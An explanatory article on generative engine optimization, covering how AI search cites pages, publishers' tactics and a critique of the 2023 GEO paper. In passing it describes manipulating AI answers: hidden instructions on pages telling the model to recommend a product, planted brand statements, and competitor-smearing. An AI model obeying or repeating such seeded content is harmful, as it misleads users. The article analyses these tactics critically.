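# Generative engine optimization: web content written to be cited by AI search

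## How AI search builds an answer and where publishers can intervene

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing, editing and placing web content so that AI search systems will retrieve, cite and repeat it. These systems, called generative engines, take a question, search the web and write an answer in prose, with links to some of the pages they used. ChatGPT search, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with ordinary search results) work this way. The name comes from a paper that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues posted in November 2023, a few months after Microsoft and Google showed their first search products that write answers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining GEO*).

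GEO grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of raising a page's position in a ranked list of search results. People in the trade disagree about how much the two differ. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's view that work on AI search is "optimizing for the search experience, and thus still SEO". Google's reason, given in its guide for site owners, is that its AI features use the same index and ranking systems as ordinary search. Microsoft, by contrast, now lists GEO by name in Bing's guidelines. Many marketers use "answer engine optimization" (AEO) to mean the same thing as GEO, though Microsoft's advertising arm uses AEO only for work aimed at AI assistants and agents.

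On an ordinary results page, the reader chooses from a list of links. A generative engine does much of the reading for them, and often the answer is all they wanted. AI Overviews alone has over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A citation in one of these answers may bring a publisher visitors. Even if nobody follows the link, the answer may have given the reader the page's facts, framing or product name. A manufacturer or a political group might care a good deal about that and hardly at all about traffic.

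### One question, stage by stage

Google's example question is how to fix a lawn full of weeds. A gardener with a small website might have one good page on removing weeds without chemicals and want that page to appear in the answer.

A site has to be open to the engine before anyone asks a question. Google requires a page to be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. For ChatGPT, the site must not block OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*. Most of the control owners have at this stage is the ability to opt out. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that since 31 August 2026, site owners everywhere have had a switch that removes their site from Google's AI features. Google says that using it does not affect ordinary rankings. Leaving OpenAI's products completely is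 slightly awkward, because a blocked page can still appear as a bare link and title in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The "noindex" tag prevents that, but only if the owner lets the crawler read it.

The engine then decides whether to search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also turn search on manually. A question about weeds doesn't need current information, so the model may well answer from what it learned in training, and then the gardener's page has no chance of being cited. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of the field (Martinez, 2026), cites one set-up in which 57.8% of repeated ChatGPT runs involved no search. The gardener can't see when this happens and can't do much about it except write about subjects that change.

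Training can still put a name into an answer without any page, which helps a well-known brand more than a gardening site. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put questions about home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use. When the answers mentioned brands that the questions had not, no cited page named the brand in 46% of those mentions.

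If the engine does search, it rarely uses the reader's own words. The model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google suggests these might be "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". The gardener's best chance is the second query. ChatGPT can also search in sequence, basing later queries on what earlier ones found. It may also use the reader's rough location and saved memories, so it might search for vegan restaurants for someone who once mentioned being vegan.

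The same question can therefore set off different searches when two people ask it, or when one person asks it twice. When Chen and Koudas compared two runs of the same question on the same day, only 2.7% of all the queries appeared in both. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data stream of ChatGPT's website instead of the API. They found that when questions were asked in Chinese, ChatGPT searched only in English in about two thirds of runs under two recent model settings. In those runs, a Chinese gardening site would probably miss its Chinese reader regardless of what was on the page.

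Bing gives site owners a partial view of this stage. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes a dashboard with a sample of "grounding queries", the key phrases the AI used to retrieve content it then cited. Since March 2026 the dashboard has also matched these phrases to the cited pages, according to PPC Land's *Bing's AI search tool now maps which pages fuel your brand's citations* (2026). Google's equivalent report has no query data. Owners can guess the likely sub-questions and answer them on the page, but Google treats creating a separate page for every variant as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

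In retrieval, the engine selects candidate pages from its index or the live web, and in ranking it puts them in order. Google uses its own index, while ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers. The candidates far outnumber the citations. In Chen and Koudas's runs, ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question and cited 3. The owners of the uncited pages never learn that ChatGPT consulted them. Bing reports citations and Google reports appearances in its AI features, but neither report covers pages that the engine retrieved and then dropped. Owners also can't see the ranking scores. OpenAI says only that it uses multiple factors and doesn't guarantee anyone a place. Publishers can change the page itself and, with more effort, what other sites publish about it.

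Researchers can see more of the retrieval step through the API, which returns the list of sources a search found. But when Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT's website and to the API, the API and Google's ordinary results together turned up only 26–28% of the exact pages that the website cited, and about half of the sites. Monitoring ChatGPT through the API, as Chen and Koudas did, therefore gives results that are related to what readers see but not the same.

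The engine then gives the language model text from the top-ranked pages. This text, called the context, is the only web content the model has as it writes. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats fetching as a separate stage, since the engine must first extract usable text from the page. Page owners have more control here than over ranking, because they choose the words and Bing lets them limit how much of the page Copilot gets. According to Search Engine Journal, the NOCACHE directive limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet, while NOARCHIVE keeps the content out of its answers altogether. Owners can't see which passage reached the model or whose pages were included with it.

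The model writes the answer from the context and attaches the citations. The citations don't reliably show which pages influenced the answer, because a model can paraphrase a page without linking to it or link to a page it barely used. The gardener can ask the engine the question and read the answer, but one try is weak evidence because the next run may search for something else. Microsoft's dashboard reports totals across many answers, but not where in an answer a citation appeared or how the page contributed.

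The last step is the reader's click through to a cited page. ChatGPT adds a tag to its outgoing links, so a site's ordinary traffic software can count these visits, but not the readers who saw a link and didn't click it. Google's report on its AI features shows publishers how often a page appeared, but has no click data.

### The chance of a citation

Martinez condenses most of this into a single identity:

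Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

It follows from the definition of conditional probability, assuming that an engine cites only pages it has retrieved. Chen and Koudas checked this assumption for ChatGPT through the API, since a model might also reproduce a web address from its training data. All 22,315 cited addresses were among the sources that ChatGPT's searches had returned.

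To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose the engine runs a search 45% of the time, retrieves the gardener's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 30% of the times it retrieves it.

| Invented case | Search runs | Retrieved, given search | Cited, given retrieved | Pr(cited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.35% |
| Rewrite raises citation by 40% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.89% |
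| Same rewrite, but retrieval drops | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.32% |
| No rewrite, retrieval doubles | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.70% |
| Citation certain once retrieved | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.50% |

The successful rewrite increases the page's citation rate by 40% in relative terms, or about half a percentage point, from 13 or 14 citations per thousand queries to roughly 19. No rewrite that acts only after retrieval can raise this page's citation rate above 4.5%, and the gain disappears if the new wording makes the page a little harder to find.

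The identity also shows that a monitoring service that discards all answers written without a search will report 3% for the starting case (0.10 × 0.30), more than double the publisher's rate across all answers. Martinez advises counting those answers as outcomes.

Pr(cited, given retrieved) covers several stages, because a retrieved page can still rank too low to reach the context. An experiment that places a page directly in the context and then edits it measures only the edit's effect once the page is there (a conditional effect). Publishers experience the total effect, which includes any changes the edit causes in retrieval, ranking and citation.

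### Many searches, one report

A deep research agent is a language-model system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. It repeats the same stages as before, and what it reads in one round influences what it searches for in the next.

ChatGPT's "Thinking" settings, which reason for longer before answering, already behave somewhat like this. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking issued an average of 11.8 queries per question over 3.2 rounds of search. It searched in more than one round for 88% of questions that required synthesis, compared with 11% of simple factual look-ups. Later queries were narrower, with over half using an operator that limits the search to a particular website, up from a quarter in the first round. Almost none repeated an earlier query.

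More searches give a page more chances to be retrieved. If each of twelve queries had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the gardener's page (invented numbers again), the chance that at least one did would be 72%. Queries in a run resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but more searches still seem likely to help. The number of citations doesn't rise in proportion. GPT-5.4 Thinking gathered about 74 main candidate pages per question and cited about 8, while the quick GPT-5.5 Instant setting gathered 23 and cited between 6 and 7. The two settings answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

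Repeated searching also gives early pages influence that a citation count misses. If the agent's first search brings up a page that recommends a particular brand of weedkiller, the agent may well search for that brand next, and the report can end up organised around it without ever linking to the original page. In a post quoted by Search Engine Journal, Microsoft has warned of a related problem, that errors in early retrieval steps "compound through subsequent reasoning steps".

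### Citation, support and reliability

Suppose the finished answer says that a certain weedkiller is safe for pets an hour after spraying, and cites the manufacturer's website, which makes exactly that claim. The cited page supports the sentence, but that doesn't show that the page is reliable, meaning likely to be right and free of undisclosed interests. The manufacturer has an obvious reason to want people to believe the claim.

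The answer might instead cite a reliable source that doesn't support the same sentence, such as a university's lawn-care page that never mentions pets. Or the university may have tested the product and published the result on a page that the engine never retrieved, in which case the answer doesn't cite the best evidence.

Researchers use two standard measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's checkable sentences that its citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. In a 2023 audit of four early engines, which Martinez summarises, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. Citing the manufacturer's page would not lower either score.

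OpenAI asks ChatGPT's users to open a cited source and see that it supports the answer, and to use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. Checking reliability takes much more work than checking support. A person or another language model can check support by comparing the sentence in the answer with the cited page. To check reliability, they need to know who published the page, what that publisher stands to gain, and what independent sources have found, and most of that is not on the page.

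## What publishers and marketers do to be cited

Site owners who want citations can edit their pages, make those pages easier for crawlers to reach, get other sites to write about them, or track how often the engines mention them. Most agencies sell some mix of the four. One agency, ViewEngine, divides its service the same way, according to Under30CEO's *7 Best AI SEO Agencies in 2027* (2026).

### Edits to the page

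Most page edits are meant to help at the citation stage, when the page is already in the model's context, by giving the model a passage it can use with little rewriting. The gardener could open the page on weeds with a one-sentence answer, add a table comparing hand-pulling with mulch, quote a named botanist, give a figure for how well each method worked, and show when the page was last updated. Martinez rates the experimental support for verifiable figures, definitions and comparisons as moderate to strong, and finds little support for formatting alone.

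Publishers write question-and-answer sections partly to get their pages retrieved, too. A heading like "How do I remove weeds without chemicals?" nearly matches a query that Google's model might generate from the lawn question. Some agencies use one template to produce many pages, each aimed at a particular search. ViewEngine offers this as "programmatic" content, and the resulting pages can resemble the mass-produced ones that Google treats as spam.

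Google says publishers don't need to write in a special way for its AI features or split pages into small pieces, a practice known as "chunking". It recommends material that other sites couldn't easily produce. For example, it prefers one home buyer's account of skipping the inspection and looking inside the sewer line to a generic list of tips for first-time buyers.

### Technical access

Technical work aims at the earliest stages, when the engine fetches and indexes a page. The basic tool is robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists which crawlers may visit. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for separate purposes, and owners can set a rule for each. A newspaper can block GPTBot, which collects material for training models, but allow OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler, and still appear in answers. An owner who blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers to keep articles out of training may not realise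 that this also stops ChatGPT from summarising the site. The fix is a simple edit to robots.txt, and OpenAI's search systems take about a day to adjust.

Structured data is a set of labels in a page's code that identify, for example, a number as a price or a block of text as a review. Google says its AI features don't require it, though it still helps a page qualify for the more elaborate kinds of ordinary search result.

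The llms.txt file is more contentious. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, proposed it as a way for a site to give AI agents information that helps them use the site. According to Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (2026), the idea that the file raises AI visibility came later from the SEO industry, which speculated that AI platforms would reward it. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, checked 137,210 domains that use its analytics product. According to Common Crawl's summary, 28% of the domains published the file, and 97% of those files received no requests during the month of the study, leaving about a thousand that did. The AI bots that fetch pages for search answers made 1.1% of the requests, according to PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests*.

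SE Ranking, another SEO software company, found no relationship between having an llms.txt file and being cited across roughly 300,000 domains, according to Search Engine Journal's *LLMs.txt Shows No Clear Effect On AI Citations, Based On 300k Domains*. The file may still be useful to coding agents, which do read it, but Google's John Mueller told an interviewer that it is "not done for search", Search Engine Journal reports. An agency that charges for one as a way to win citations has no evidence that it works.

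### Placement on other sites

An AI search engine can recommend a product without citing its maker if it retrieves another page that praises the product. Marketers therefore try to get their clients into news stories, Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and lists of the "best" products in a category. They want to give the engine more pages where it can find the client's name, and to influence the wording of its answer. The client's own site may gain no citations from this work.

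"Best of" lists appeal to publishers and marketers because the engines often search for them. Rijo reports that Peec AI, a monitoring company, collected 5 million AI-generated search queries in April 2026 and found that ChatGPT had added "best" to about 15% of its queries. The choice of site also depends on the engine. ChatGPT relies more on Wikipedia and AI Overviews cite Reddit more, according to the marketing adviser Kevin Indig in Search Engine Journal's *How Much Can We Influence AI Responses?*.

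Press coverage has the best reputation of these tactics, but the evidence for it is weaker than marketers suggest. Martinez discusses a study that found that engines favour independent coverage over companies' own pages. The study had industry support, and because it was observational, it doesn't show that coverage causes recommendations, since popular products tend to get both.

Companies can also pay for the praise or write it themselves. In a January 2026 Wall Street Journal column, Christopher Mims described one such service from First Page Sage, an agency that began in SEO. The agency puts a "brand authority statement" about a client on at least ten websites, typically ones that belong to its other clients. Mims writes that if a hot-tub maker wants to be ChatGPT's first answer for people with sciatica, calling its product "highest-rated for sciatica" on various company blogs can be enough.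 Evan Bailyn, the agency's chief executive, says chatbots look for superlatives because they are trying to put together a narrative. This account comes largely from the agency, and Mims describes no trial that compared answers with and without the statements.

Companies can also promote their products on forums. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school uses the term "synthetic content" for material written to influence AI engines, such as a detailed answer that a company posts from another account to recommend its own product.

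Placement seems to work best for companies that few people have written about. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist who studies AI citations, told Mims that a model's answers are harder to influence on subjects about which it already has a lot of information. Many of Bailyn's clients are obscure makers of specialised products such as industrial fittings. Bailyn couldn't help one client that wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, because major news outlets had already reported where the company came from.

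### Monitoring

Monitoring estimates the combined result of all the stages but doesn't act on any of them. A vendor such as Profound, Peec AI or Semrush puts a fixed set of questions to several engines on a schedule and records the answers. The usual measures are the mention rate (the share of answers that name the brand), the citation rate (the share that link to its site) and share of voice, which compares the brand's mentions with its competitors'. Many tools also score how favourable the answers are, in HubSpot's case from −100 to +100.

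BrandGEO's *AI visibility audits for brands & agencies* includes a sample of the report that clients pay for. The sample, which BrandGEO labels as illustrative, gives an invented brand a score out of 100 on each engine and shows the change since the previous week. It also recommends publishing three press mentions, for a projected gain of 12 points in four weeks. The points are on BrandGEO's own scale, so even a correct projection would not show whether the client's sales would change.

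Weekly changes in a brand's mention rate are often noise. When someone runs the same prompt five times, only 20% of the brands show up consistently, according to Indig. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of naming a brand and a tool collects 20 answers a week. In about nine weeks out of ten, the reported mention rate will fall between 15% and 45%, even though the underlying chance hasn't changed. Martinez suggests starting with seven or eight repetitions of each prompt and adding more if the result is still too uncertain for the decision at hand. He also advises varying the prompt's wording and the date it is run.

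The choice of questions can matter more than the number of repetitions. Martinez describes a preprint that tested ChatGPT and Perplexity on products from 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of its answers to questions about the general category. For Perplexity the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. If a dashboard mostly tracks questions that name the client, its scores will therefore look excellent but show very little about whether new customers ever hear of the client.

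### What the trade charges and promises

The sellers of generative engine optimization are mostly SEO firms, content agencies and public relations agencies that have added it to their services, along with software companies that sell dashboards. The buyers Mims describes are small and midsize businesses, though political groups can use the same methods.

Prices for GEO services vary widely. Moraru (2026), in *GEO Services Cost*, puts agency fees at $10,000 to over $50,000 a month and tracking tools at $29 to over $1,000. Ten days later, the same public relations trade site published Everything-PR's *AEO Services Cost* (2026), which gives a range from $50 a month for a tracking tool to $15,000 or more for an agency programme. Quotes may therefore differ depending on whether a buyer asks for GEO or AEO.

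Sellers differ in how much they promise. In *Questions to Ask an AEO Agency Before You Pay*, published on his own agency's website, Sanchez (2026) says that clients are mostly buying SEO under a newer name and that nobody can promise a place in an AI answer. CGTN (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, reported on a company that claimed it could put a client's product in the top three on virtually any AI platform and said it had served more than 200 clients in a year.

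Most success stories measure success by referral traffic, meaning visits that arrive through a link from another site or app. Bailyn says AI now accounts for 44% of his clients' referrals on average, whereas 90% came from Google a year earlier. The figure covers only his own clients, and he doesn't separate the effect of his agency's work from the general growth in chatbot use. Mims cites an estimate by Similarweb, a web analytics company, that chatbots sent people to websites over 230 million times a month by September 2025, three times as often as a year before, so a site that only kept pace would have seen its AI referrals rise by 200%.

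London Loves Business' *Six of the top GEO agencies in the UK (2026)* credits one agency, Reboot Online, with a 194.72% rise in AI referrals for an unnamed client. If the case study covers a similar year, that client did about as well as the average website. Sequentis, which tops the list, reports a 476% rise for a ticket seller, but adds that use of AI assistants grew everywhere in the same period and that its work was only one cause.

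This article and Under30CEO's are both "best of" lists, the kind of page that agencies try to get their clients onto. Under30CEO ranked ViewEngine first of seven agencies using five questions, and did not use reviews, ratings or price in the ranking. It took its details on the other six from their profiles on Clutch, a directory of agencies. An engine that retrieves the list to answer a question about the best AI SEO agency may well repeat the ranking and leave out how Under30CEO arrived at it.

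### Classifying an edit

Trade terms like "AI-ready content" don't identify the changes someone made to a page. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing every edit by its layer, action and signal.

| Dimension | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where is the edit? | Surface form; information content; document structure; attribution and source signals; model-facing content; multimodal representation |
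| Action | What does the editor do? | Insert; delete; substitute; rephrase; reorder; compress; restructure |
| Signal | Which cue does the edit target? | Query matching; evidence support; authority and credibility; salience and extractability; comparative framing; persuasion; model control |

Surface form covers wording and tone, and model-facing content means instructions addressed to the model. Salience is how prominent a piece of information is, and extractability is how easily a model can reuse it. The signal records only the aim of an edit, so finding out whether the edit works requires an experiment.

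Here is an invented paragraph from the gardener's page:

> Dandelions have long taproots and can grow back. In April we pulled 60 from our lawn the day after rain, and 45 had not regrown by June. Our soil is sandy, so results on clay may be worse.

And the same paragraph after an agency has edited it:

> How do I remove dandelions without chemicals? Pull them out the day after rain. In April we pulled 60 dandelions from our own lawn the day after rain, and 45 had not regrown by June. Dandelions have long taproots and can grow back.

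| Change | Layer | Action | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening becomes a question | Surface form | Rephrase | Query matching |
| A direct answer appears | Information content | Insert | Salience and extractability |
| The test result moves ahead of the taproots | Document structure | Reorder | Salience and extractability |
| The warning about clay disappears | Information content | Delete | Unspecified |

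The last signal is unspecified because the motive isn't clear from the text. The agency may have cut the warning to save space or to make the gardener sound more certain. Wen and colleagues tell annotators not to guess in such cases. They also require annotators to record a missing caveat as a change of content, even if the new version reads smoothly.

The classification is meant to make experiments comparable. A method that may rewrite a whole page has an advantage over one that may only add a sentence, and comparing their scores directly hides this. Wen and colleagues haven't yet reported whether independent annotators would label the same edits the same way. Their scheme covers changes to one source while the others stay fixed, so it suits page edits much better than placement, which adds new sources.

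### Honest optimization and manipulation

Helpful edits and manipulative ones both try to raise a source's visibility, so Martinez separates them by the limits they respect. He proposes four tests, and a technique has to pass all of them:

1. The facts and qualifications remain true.
2. Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
3. The page informs its readers and contains no hidden commands to the model.
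4. The page discloses any commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

The dandelion edit easily passes three of these tests. The numbers are the gardener's own, assuming there is some record of them, the page contains no instructions to the model, and nobody is hiding an interest. It fails the first because the warning is missing, so a reader with a clay lawn would expect too much. Restoring that one sentence would fix this, and the question, the direct answer and the new order could stay.

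The hot-tub statements are harder to judge. They pass the third test because they contain no commands. "Highest-rated for sciatica" passes the first two only if someone has collected ratings from people with sciatica and the maker was rated highest. Even a true statement fails the fourth test if the blog publishing it doesn't disclose that it shares an agency with the hot-tub maker.

A page with a hidden instruction telling the model to recommend a product fails the third test, even if the rest of the page is accurate, the reviews are genuine and the seller is obvious. This is why a page has to pass every test. The second half of the fourth test deals with feeding AI systems false information about rival brands. CGTN reports that some Chinese providers sell this as a "competitor-smearing" service.

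The tests are weaker for placement because they apply to one page at a time. Ten blogs could each carry a true, properly disclosed statement about the hot tub, and a model that retrieved several of them might still treat one company's claim as agreement among independent sources. A model can also repeat a recommendation from an article labeled as sponsored without including the label.

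## The 2023 experiment that named the field and what its 40% figure means

The best-known evidence for adding quotations, figures and references to a page comes from the paper that named the field. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2024, reported that edits like these can raise a page's visibility in AI answers by "up to 40%". That figure is a change in how much of an answer cites a page that the model has already received. The experiment didn't involve ChatGPT's search, though according to Martinez, people often turn the figure into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

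### Nine ways to rewrite a page

Aggarwal and colleagues assembled 10,000 queries into a benchmark called GEO-bench. Some are real searches from Bing and Google, others are essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, or questions from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations, and GPT-4 wrote some more. About 80% ask for information. For each query, the researchers saved the text of Google's top five results. (Wen and colleagues mention a separate 2026 benchmark for ranking manipulation that is also called GEO-Bench.)

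The researchers then gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, a query and the text of its five pages, and told it to put a citation after every sentence of its answer. For each of the 1,000 test queries, they picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 write nine new versions of it, and compared the answers produced with the original page and with each new version. The model wrote five answers each time because its wording varies.

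Three of the rewrites add evidence to the page: quotations, statistics or references to sources. Three change its style, making the text more fluent, easier to understand or more authoritative. The last three add technical terms, unusual words or keywords from the query. Adding query keywords, known as keyword stuffing, is an old SEO trick.

### Measuring a page's share of an answer

The simpler of the paper's two formulas gives a page's share of the words in an answer:

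Word count(c, r) = Σ |s| over the sentences that cite c ÷ Σ |s| over all sentences in r

Here c is the cited page, r is the answer, and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. If a sentence cites several pages, each page gets an equal share of the words.

The second formula, position-adjusted word count, gives later sentences less weight:

Position-adjusted word count(c, r) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|) over the sentences that cite c ÷ Σ |s| over all sentences in r

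The term pos(s) is the sentence's position. The paper doesn't define |S| precisely, but it is presumably the number of sentences in the answer. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the pages' shares add up to 100%.

Suppose a model answers the lawn question in three sentences, using the gardener's page and a university's lawn-care page:

The day after rain is a good time to pull dandelions because their roots come out easily (gardener). Setting the mower higher lets the grass grow thick enough to shade out most new seedlings (university). Both methods take longer than herbicide, and neither works on every weed (gardener, university).

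| Sentence | Words | Weight | Gardener's words | University's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.717 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.513 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.368 | 6 | 6 |

By plain word count, the gardener gets 18 of the 40 words, or 45%, and the university gets 55%. With the position weights, the gardener's score is (12 × 0.717 + 6 × 0.368) ÷ 40, or about 0.27, and the university's is (16 × 0.513 + 6 × 0.368) ÷ 40, or about 0.26. Rescaled to total 100%, the scores become 51% for the gardener and 49% for the university. The gardener comes out ahead because the answer opens with the gardener's advice.

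Neither formula takes account of what the sentences say. For that, the researchers used a third measure, "subjective impression", in which GPT-3.5 reads the answer and scores each citation on seven aspects:

- how relevant the cited material is to the query
- how much the answer relies on it
- how unusual the material is
- how varied it is
- how prominent its position seems
- how much of the answer it seems to fill
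- how likely a reader is to click the citation

The last of these is only the model's estimate of clicks, since no readers took part. Such model-generated scores are poorly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled them to have the same mean and variance as the position-adjusted word counts. A subjective score of 24.7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same scale, not as a percentage. A further weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the edits and the answers and then judged them.

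### Where the 40% comes from

| Rewrite | Position-adjusted word count | Change from unedited page | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | – | 19.3 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | +41% | 24.7 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | +31% | 23.7 |
| Fluency | 24.7 | +28% | 21.9 |
| Cited sources | 24.6 | +27% | 21.9 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | +18% | 21.4 |
| Easy to understand | 22.0 | +14% | 20.5 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% | 22.9 |
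| Unusual words | 20.5 | +6% | 20.4 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | −8% | 20.2 |

With five pages in the context, the average page's share is 20%, and the randomly chosen pages started close to that, at 19.3%. Adding quotations raised their share to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting share (7.9 ÷ 19.3). By plain word count, the gain is like going from 39 words to about 56 in a 200-word answer.

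The paper's introduction attributes gains of over 40% to quotations, statistics and citations as a group, but only quotations reached that level. On subjective impression, quotations produced a gain of 28%. An appendix gives the scores with their variation over five random seeds, and its figures differ slightly from the main ones. There, the unedited page scores 19.8 and the page with quotations 27.1. That gain of 7.3 points, or 37%, is far larger than the reported variation of 0.6 points on each score. The penalty for keyword stuffing looks less certain, because in the appendix a keyword-stuffed page scores the same as an unedited one.

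The authoritative rewrite raised the position-adjusted word count by 10%, and the paper lists it among the "high-performing" methods. Yet the paper also reports "no significant improvement" and concludes that generative engines are already somewhat robust to a persuasive tone. The subjective scores don't fit that conclusion very well. GPT-3.5 rated the authoritative pages above those with added references, so the tone may have influenced the model's ratings more than the answers it wrote. The rewrite worked best on debate questions and history.

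Other rewrites also did better on some subjects than others. Statistics helped most with law, government and opinion questions, and quotations helped most with people and society, explanations, and history. GPT-4 assigned these categories, and the researchers warn that the labels can be noisy. In a smaller test on 200 queries, they also combined the four best rewrites in pairs. Fluency plus statistics did best, beating every method used alone by more than 5.5%.

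### One page's gain is another's loss

Because the five shares always add up to 100%, one page can gain visibility only if the others lose it. When the edited page's share rose from 19.3% to 27.2%, the combined share of the other four fell from 80.7% to 72.8%, an average loss of about two percentage points each.

Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote only one of the five pages in the main experiment, but they also tried applying the same rewrite to all five at once. When they added references to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects, roughly doubling the fifth page's visibility and reducing the first page's by over a fifth. Improving the fluency of all five pages changed little.

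The fifth-ranked page gained 115% when all five pages added references, so the figure doesn't show what a low-ranked page would gain by adding them alone, though people sometimes quote it that way. The percentages also exaggerate the difference between the first and fifth pages, because the fifth probably started with a small share of the answer. If its share rose from 9.3% to 20%, it would gain 115%, while a fall from 28.7% to 20% would be a 30% loss for the first page. These starting shares are guesses, because the paper doesn't report them by rank, but they suggest a possible explanation: rewriting every page in the same way may have made the five more alike, and the model may then have divided its answer more evenly among them.

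Aggarwal and colleagues see this result as good news for small publishers, who struggle to reach the top of Google because they have fewer links and less established websites. They are partly right, but a page in fifth place already ranks above almost every other page on the web, and the paper doesn't report who owned the fifth-ranked pages. A small site in fiftieth place would have gained nothing, because the model would never have received its page.

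### The Perplexity test

The researchers also tested 200 of the queries on Perplexity. They couldn't choose which web pages it used, so they uploaded the five texts as files and made sure it answered only from those. The test therefore shows how a commercial product used documents it already had, but it doesn't show whether Perplexity would have found the rewritten pages on the web.

Adding quotations again did best on position-adjusted word count, raising it from 24.1 to 29.1, or about 21% (the paper reports 22%). Adding statistics raised it by 9%, but raised subjective impression by 37%, from 24.7 to 33.9. Keyword stuffing lowered position-adjusted word count by 9%.

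The two measures diverged more on Perplexity than in the main experiment. Adding references to sources raised the position-adjusted word count by 11% but cut subjective impression from 24.7 to 19.0. Keyword stuffing lowered the position-adjusted word count but raised subjective impression to 28.1. The paper doesn't discuss either result. A publisher who tracked only one of the measures could misjudge both edits.

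### What the experiment leaves out

All these results measure how an edit affects a page that is already in the context, because each page was there before and after the edit. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test how the edits affect search rankings. They expected little effect because the edits don't change a site's links or domain name, but adding or removing words can change which queries a page matches. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of candidate pages as the standard way to compare GEO methods, so much of the later research also leaves the effect on rankings untested.

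The set-up also made citations unusually easy to get. GPT-3.5 had five pages and an instruction to cite something after every sentence, whereas ChatGPT cites only a few of the pages it consults. A page's average share can rise because the model cites it in more answers, or because the model devotes more words to it in answers that would have cited it anyway. Only the first changes the probability of citation, and the headline figures don't separate the two, so the 41% can't be used directly in the formula for that probability.

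GEO-bench also supplies clean text, so the experiment skips the step where an engine extracts text from a web page. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* criticises GEO research in general for neglecting this step and the limit on how much text fits in the context. A quotation has no effect if the engine cuts off the page before reaching it.

No one clicked on anything in the experiment either. The position weights are meant to reflect readers paying more attention to the start of an answer, and the evidence cited for this comes from studies of clicks on ordinary search results. The same may well be true of AI answers, but people read three paragraphs of prose differently from a list of ten links. A larger share of an answer could even reduce visits to a page, if the answer now includes the one fact that people used to click for.

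The paper's most awkward gap is that it doesn't show whether the claims its rewrites add are true. In one example, the rewrite of a page on Swiss chocolate credits the page's consumption figures to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility for that query rises by 132.4%. In another, the rewrite of a page about robots and jobs adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement", and the page's visibility rises by 65.5%. The paper doesn't show where the survey or the 70% came from. According to the caption, the edits add no substantial new information, but a new statistic is new information. Unless readers can trace it to a source, it fails Martinez's test that they should be able to verify a page's statistics.

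More recent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond those examples. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 apply the 2023 statistics method to descriptions of 80 fictional products. An automated checker then compared the numbers in each description with the product's specifications and flagged all 80 descriptions, including one that claimed an "18% improvement in heat retention". The method's prompt asks for compelling statistics and permits hypothetical data, so the model was following its instructions. The checker seems reliable, since it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on all 50 descriptions they examined.

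The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having evidence from the effect of appearing to have it. A gardener who reports how many dandelions grew back and a seller who makes up a percentage would both be using the "statistics" method.

### Later tests on newer models

In the closest replication, *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues ran all nine rewrites on GEO-bench's test queries but changed both the model and the pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers, and the five pages for each query came from ClueWeb22, a large stored collection of web pages, instead of Google's results.

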